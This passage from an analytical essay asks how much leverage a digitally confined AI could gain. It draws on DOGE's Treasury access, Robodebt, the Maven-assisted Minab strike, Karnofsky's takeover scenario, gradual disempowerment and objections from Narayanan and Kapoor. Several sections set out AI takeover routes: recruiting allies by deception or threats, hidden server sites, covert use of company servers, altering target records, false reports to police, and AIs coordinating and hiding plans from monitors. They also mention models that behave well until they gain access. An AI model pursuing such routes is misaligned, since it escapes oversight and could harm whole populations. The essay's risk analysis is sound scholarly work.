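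Marko Elez, a software engineer who had worked for Elon Musk's companies, had more direct access. The bureau gave him a monitored laptop and copies of the source code that he could edit without affecting the live systems. He was supposed to be able to read payment data but not change it. He resigned 16 days after his appointment, on February 6. The bureau later discovered that it had mistakenly given him permission to change the database of the system that agencies use to certify payments. He had opened that database once, under supervision.

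Nineteen states sued on February 7. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump* records all the rulings below except the one on March 7, which came in a separate case brought by unions. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Can Keep Access to Treasury Payment Systems, Court Says* (2025) covers that ruling.

| Date in 2025 | Ruling |
|---|---|
| February 8 | A New York judge restricts access to career staff with clearance, training and a need for it |
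| February 11 | Vargas lets Senate-confirmed Treasury officers back in |
| February 21 | Vargas bars the DOGE team from systems with personal or confidential financial data |
| March 7 | A Washington judge refuses to block the team's access |
| April 11 | Vargas admits one new team member |
| May 27 | Vargas admits four more, and anyone later who meets five conditions |

Vargas's February 21 order was narrower than the states had requested. She refused to stop the Treasury from developing ways to flag and pause payments for reasons outside its legal business, because the harm the states had shown was the possible exposure of their bank details. She objected to how hastily the Treasury had given the team access, and she gave it a chance to correct this.

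A second ruling, Vargas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), sets out the five conditions. Team members must be lawfully hired Treasury employees and work under Treasury officials' supervision. They must have the same vetting as other Treasury staff and receive specified training, and there must be safeguards against leaks. An AI could not meet these conditions because it cannot be an employee, but they would not obviously stop a qualified employee from using one.

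The case produced no clear ruling on how far such access can go. The government appealed in July 2025. By March 2026 the states were arguing in their *Brief for state appellees* (2026) that the appeal no longer mattered because DOGE had disbanded. In a parallel case, a divided appeals court lifted limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026).

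Neither man had to break in, because the bureau's staff handed over the laptop. They saw the security risks at once but complied because the president had signed an order and the secretary had approved the plan. An outsider with the same programming skill but no appointment would have had to get past those staff. People sometimes cite the episode as proof that a few programmers can seize a government's finances, but it depended on that official approval. It does show that an extraordinary amount of money runs through one bureau, and that a mistaken setting can give someone more power over a system than anyone intended.

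The courts' power worked the same way. A judge in New York changed who could log in to Treasury computers by issuing a written order. Because Treasury officials accepted that the order bound them, they responded with 12 sworn statements, totaling 54 pages, to get access for one engineer.

### Unlawful debts that people paid

People can also obey a decision that nobody had the authority to make. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt program compared people's benefit records with their tax records and sent demands for repayment, increasingly without an official checking each case.

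The program miscalculated people's income. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the program divided each total evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half, the program would count $1,000 of income in every two-week period, including the 13 in which the person had earned nothing. It would then bill the person for much of the benefit.

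The government later conceded in court that such debts had no legal basis. When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

Most of those people had at least some money taken, although the demands were invalid. Some paid because they assumed a letter from the government was right, or because they no longer had the payslips to disprove it. In other cases the government deducted the money from their benefits or tax refunds, which it could do by changing an entry in a database.

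Robodebt is a stronger example of people obeying software than anything in the digital government scores, but the software acted in the government's name. The same letter from an unknown sender would have looked like fraud. An AI acting for itself could get this kind of obedience only by posing as an official body or by working inside one whose staff did not check what it sent. The lawsuits also show that such obedience can be temporary, since the government had to return the money once a court examined the legal basis.

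### Maven and the strike on Minab

Military decisions are the hardest test of digital systems because they can be irreversible within minutes. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform built on Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

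A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had reviewed them around the clock, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. But the decisions may have taken much longer than the pace of strikes suggests, because militaries prepare target lists long before a war and officers may have studied many of these sites for months. The figure also covers strikes that Maven helped with in some way, so it does not show that Maven selected the targets.

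One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, reportedly killing more than 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all. The mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

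Accounts differ on what caused the Minab school strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces it to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault. These accounts could all be true, since a program that works as designed will recommend a school if its data describes the building as a military site. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so it is still unknown how much the software contributed.

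David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision on the Minab strike. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that humans make the final decisions when the military uses such systems. His company's model Claude was reportedly running within Maven at the time, and he said he did not know what role, if any, it had played at Minab. Neither claim about human decisions is direct evidence about this strike, because Petraeus was stating a belief and Amodei was describing a general rule.

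Even if both men are right, a human decision may have done little to prevent the error. An officer who approves a target usually sees a summary, coordinates and images, all delivered as data. If the record is out of date, the officer can have full legal authority, take the decision seriously and still approve a strike on a school. The crew that fires the missile knows even less and must trust that others have checked. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended, but that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up.

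A digitally confined AI with access to such a system could affect a strike without having the authority to order one, by changing which sites appear on the target list or how the record describes them. Its reach would still be indirect, because officers have to approve the target and crews have to act, but both are trained to do so quickly when an order comes through the proper channel. An outside AI would first have to get into a closely guarded network, while one the military had installed would already be inside it.

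The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the new checks compare each record with recent images of the site, since software can review thousands of sites faster than analysts can. It will help much less if the new checks rely on the same outdated records as the first system.

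## Why a share of activity is not a share of leverage

The bureau that makes most US federal payments produces a tiny part of the country's output, and the officers who approve targets in Maven produce even less. Both have far more leverage than their share of output suggests. Knowing how much work people can do remotely is therefore not enough to judge how much power a digitally confined AI could gain.

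Some writers on AI risk believe such an AI could gain enough power to overpower humanity. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Data steers much of what a society does, including its physical work.
2. An AI can get access to the systems and accounts that the data passes through.
3. People and networked machines carry out whatever physical work the AI needs.
4. Those who could refuse, disconnect the AI or use force against it do not, or act too late.

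The share of remote work is evidence mainly for the first premise, which is also the easiest to accept. Steffenson notes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that power grids, water systems, financial networks and hospitals all went online because it was more efficient. Caracas lost power before dawn on January 3, 2026, while US special forces were seizing Venezuela's president. Georgia Tech's *Hacking the Grid* describes a digital attack that night on networks that help run the city. A cyberattack can evidently cut a city's power, although the attacker in this case was a government that could also send soldiers.

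### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay defends the argument without assuming superhuman intelligence. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human skills coordinate to overthrow humanity, leaving their motives to other essays, and argues that they could succeed in killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

He first calculates how many copies of an AI system could be run. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he puts the number at several hundred million copies, each running for about a year, if whoever trained the first human-level system used the same computing power to run it. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their number might reach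 billions.

A headcount gives a share of the world's labor, but it shows little about leverage. Millions of people do office work without controlling the firms that employ them. The copies would also start out on computers that their developer owns and can switch off.

Karnofsky therefore adds a second step, in which the AIs obtain an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers safely. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, and have those allies rent buildings and servers under the allies' own names. They might exploit security flaws to use a company's servers while the servers appear to be doing the company's work. If they already operated drones, they might defend a site or make a deal with a government. From there they could earn money, recruit more allies, develop weapons and set up robot factories, until others hesitated to attack them,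 as countries now hesitate to attack some small states.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which supplies the third and fourth premises. Karnofsky calls this step necessarily speculative. Parts of it have precedents, such as the Americans who kept laptops at home for North Korean programmers. But a site for millions of copies would need far more power and equipment than a laptop does. Karnofsky thinks a fairly small space could be enough, perhaps underground or split between several places. The site would still have a landlord and an electricity supplier, either of whom might ask questions.

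### Handing over the work willingly

A slower version of the argument doesn't require any AI to hide or conspire. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve human interests fairly well. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and governments need people. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, so firms depend on people as workers and customers. If AI replaced most workers, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

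Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. A firm whose AI chooses suppliers and investments in seconds gains an advantage over a rival whose managers review every choice, and the rival has to follow or shrink. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so fewer of them are able to take it back. Firms that profit from relying on AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favor of relying on it more.

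Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or government payments, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

This version supports the second and fourth premises differently. The AI gets access because its owners grant it, and people don't disconnect it because doing so would put them at a disadvantage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likewise predicts that growing economic and strategic benefits will lead people to use AI in higher-stakes settings with broader permissions.

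*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind for all assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair, but the argument of Kulveit and colleagues only needs progress to continue and doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

A more serious problem for an AI without a body is that people would remain indispensable. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, cheap cognitive work raises pay in other occupations by about a third. Electricians and nurses could still strike, and governments would still need their taxes. Full gradual disempowerment therefore seems to require capable robots as well. Partial disempowerment seems possible without them, because budgeting, hiring and policymaking are mostly cognitive work, and people could lose control of them even while physical jobs paid well.

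### Why a small input can matter so much

A small sector can have great leverage partly because output can depend heavily on something cheap. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after its O-rings, which are rubber seals, became brittle in record cold and leaked, as Conversable Economist recounts. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that such weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging just one link can do great harm. For example, someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

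Barnett's production function shows the asymmetry. Take an input with software's 2 percent share of GDP and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If S is the supply of this input, everything else stays the same, and both S and output start at 1, then output is

Y = 1/(0.98 + 0.02/S)

Jones and Tonetti calculated that an unlimited supply of the input adds only 2 percent to output. They did not calculate the effect of losing most of the input, but it follows from the same formula. If the economy loses 99 percent of the input, S is 0.01 and 0.02/S is 2, so output falls by about two thirds, to 1/2.98 (about 0.34) of its original level.

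| Supply of the input | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2% |
| Doubles | +1% |
| Falls by 50% | −2% |
| Falls by 90% | −15% |
| Falls by 99% | −66% |

Losing half of the input would reduce output by about as much as an unlimited supply would increase it. Losses become very large only when nearly all of the input disappears.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Losing 99 percent of the input cuts output by 95 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, but by only 19 percent if it is 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 the asymmetry reverses, because unlimited supply raises output without limit, while losing 99 percent of the input cuts it by about 9 percent. Any figure for a 99 percent loss is extrapolated from much smaller changes.

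The formula also leaves out time. If every software company stopped work tomorrow, existing programs would keep running and output would probably fall slowly. If the programs themselves stopped, payments and deliveries could fail within hours, though over months firms would find substitutes, restore backups and return to paper where they could. The 2 percent measures what software earns, which is a poor guide to how quickly its loss would be felt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how trouble in finance can restrict production and trouble in transport can create shortages, but adds that redundancy and reliable fallbacks make an economy more resilient.

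An industry can be vital to an economy without any firm in it having much leverage, because even a large possible loss gives leverage only to someone who can cause it. Suppose ten independent companies each supply a tenth of the input. If one withdraws, output falls by 0.2 percent, and the others can expand to fill the gap. The two-thirds loss would occur only if nearly all of the supply failed at once, through a shared flaw, a common owner or coordination.

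Destruction also doesn't always give an attacker leverage. An attacker who wipes a bank's records does great harm but gives the bank no reason to obey. To get something in return, the attacker must be able to stop or reverse the damage, and the victim must believe that paying will help. Hospitals and companies do pay criminals to unlock their files, but this kind of leverage usually brings in money and seldom lasting control.

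In a May 2026 talk, Jones concluded that the large benefits of AI will arrive slowly but "harms can come quickly". He distinguishes the catastrophic risk of people misusing AI from that of AI itself becoming more powerful than humanity. His hacking example is about misuse, but the weak-link argument applies to both risks, since damage to a power grid is equally harmful whoever causes it.

He also estimates what protection might be worth. At the conventional value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. He notes that the calculation is incomplete because it leaves out how well the spending would work.

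### Who gives an AI access

The best-developed objection targets the second premise. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes capability, which is what a system is able to do, from power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. The usual fear is that growing capability gives AI power, which then leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They have little faith in making already powerful systems safe.

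Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to grant access in stages, letting a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They also recommend borrowing the principle of *least privilege* from computer security, which gives each user only the access a task requires. An AI that drafts invoices, for example, doesn't need permission to pay them.

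One reply is that a good record shows how a system behaves while it has little power. A system that behaved well only until it had enough access would pass every earlier stage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but treat it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems to help detect deception. That may work, but the objection then depends on detection methods keeping pace with the models.

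The other main reply is about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose to firms without it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think requiring a person to approve every action will either become a formality or lose out to something less safe. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cutoffs, and they expect the market to punish poorly controlled AI. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which had weaker safety records. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample, where companies faced much less pressure because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

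If an AI ran a firm's accounts, the owner would soon notice missing money. A gradual change in which suppliers get contracts, or which applicants get interviews, would be much harder to trace.

Institutions also don't always grant access in stages. The US Treasury gave a newly appointed engineer a laptop and copies of its payment code within days, because senior officials had approved it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their objection doesn't cover systems such as Maven, where a mistake can be irreversible. Their objection seems strongest against an AI acting for itself, which starts with no access, and weakest where a government or army is in a hurry.

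Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which bears on the third premise. Existing tests of such persuasion involve only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. If the prediction is right, recruiting allies through manipulation becomes harder, but recruiting them with money doesn't, because people who host a stranger's computers for a fee probably believe it is in their interest.

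### Electricity, chips and force

An AI depends on physical work more immediately than people depend on AI. A town can manage for a week without chatbots, but a model stops running when its servers lose power. Utility crews have to keep the electricity flowing, and technicians have to replace failed parts. Jones lists the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML as an example of a weak link. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that bottlenecks arise wherever a few organizations control the flow of something AI needs. The calculation about small inputs therefore applies to the AI too, because it would be vulnerable to losing any one of these inputs.

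An AI's dependence on people to maintain and supply its hardware gives them a veto only if they know what to stop and are willing to stop it. A technician who replaces a drive doesn't know what the server is computing. A utility would cut power to a building full of servers if it knew a hostile AI was using them, but in Karnofsky's scenario a person owns the building on paper and pays the bills. Existing chips would also keep working for some time after new supplies stopped. The dependence is a serious obstacle to an AI that people recognize as a threat, but less so if the AI looks like an ordinary customer.

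People also control the law and the means to enforce it. A court can order a company to shut down its AI, and police can enter a data center and switch off the machines. An AI without a body can't physically stop them unless it controls armed machines or has armed allies. But police and soldiers receive their instructions and much of their information as data. False reports could send them to the wrong place, as outdated records may have done at Minab. The deception might work for hours or days, but it would get harder to maintain as people compared the reports with what they saw.

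Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares an AI takeover to a civil war or revolution, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning together. The comparison is of limited help, since governments suppress many revolts, often because they control the roads, barracks and power stations.

### Leverage that others can take away

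In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. Lawfare reported in October that they returned on July 1, less than three weeks after the order. A single order to one company had stopped all the work customers were giving those models, however much that was.

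The episode is good evidence that people can still revoke an AI's access on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about the future, because customers could switch to other models and nothing suggests that these two resisted. If a country's hospitals and banks all depended on one model, a government would hesitate much longer before switching it off. Revoking the access of a copy running on computers that nobody had identified would also be hard.

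Rivals also limit how much leverage an activity gives. Steffenson reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with such a model could do great damage, but a defender can use it to find the same flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor think the defender often has the advantage, because it can test its own systems continuously and repair them. That advantage is smaller for old equipment in power stations and waterworks, where a repair may require a shutdown.

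Karnofsky doubts that competition between AIs would protect people, because the AIs might coordinate against humans. In that case, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of people. But coordination is one of his starting assumptions, and it is more plausible for some groups of AIs than for others. Copies of one model share their training and may respond alike to the same opportunity. Models from competing companies or hostile governments would have to find one another, agree on a plan and hide it from owners who use rival AI systems to watch for such plans.

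Resilience could reduce leverage by limiting the harm from losing any one system. A hospital that can admit patients on paper has less to fear from whoever controls its software, and so does a bank that can switch suppliers in a day. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to be limited more by human and organizational change than by progress in AI capabilities. But organizations that adapt slowly to AI may also be slow to prepare for its failure.

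The last limit is that many decisions have force only if other people obey them. Whether AI already has this kind of authority is disputed. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems have become centers of power and that policymakers should stop treating them only as products or infrastructure. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) rejects the idea that AI will lead to a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

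An AI that screens benefit claims can change thousands of lives, but if the agency tells its staff and its bank to ignore the AI's decisions, the claims the AI approves will not be paid. The AI could keep its power against the agency's wishes only if the staff and the bank kept obeying it. They might do so because they had been deceived, feared the consequences of stopping, or no longer knew how to do the work themselves.
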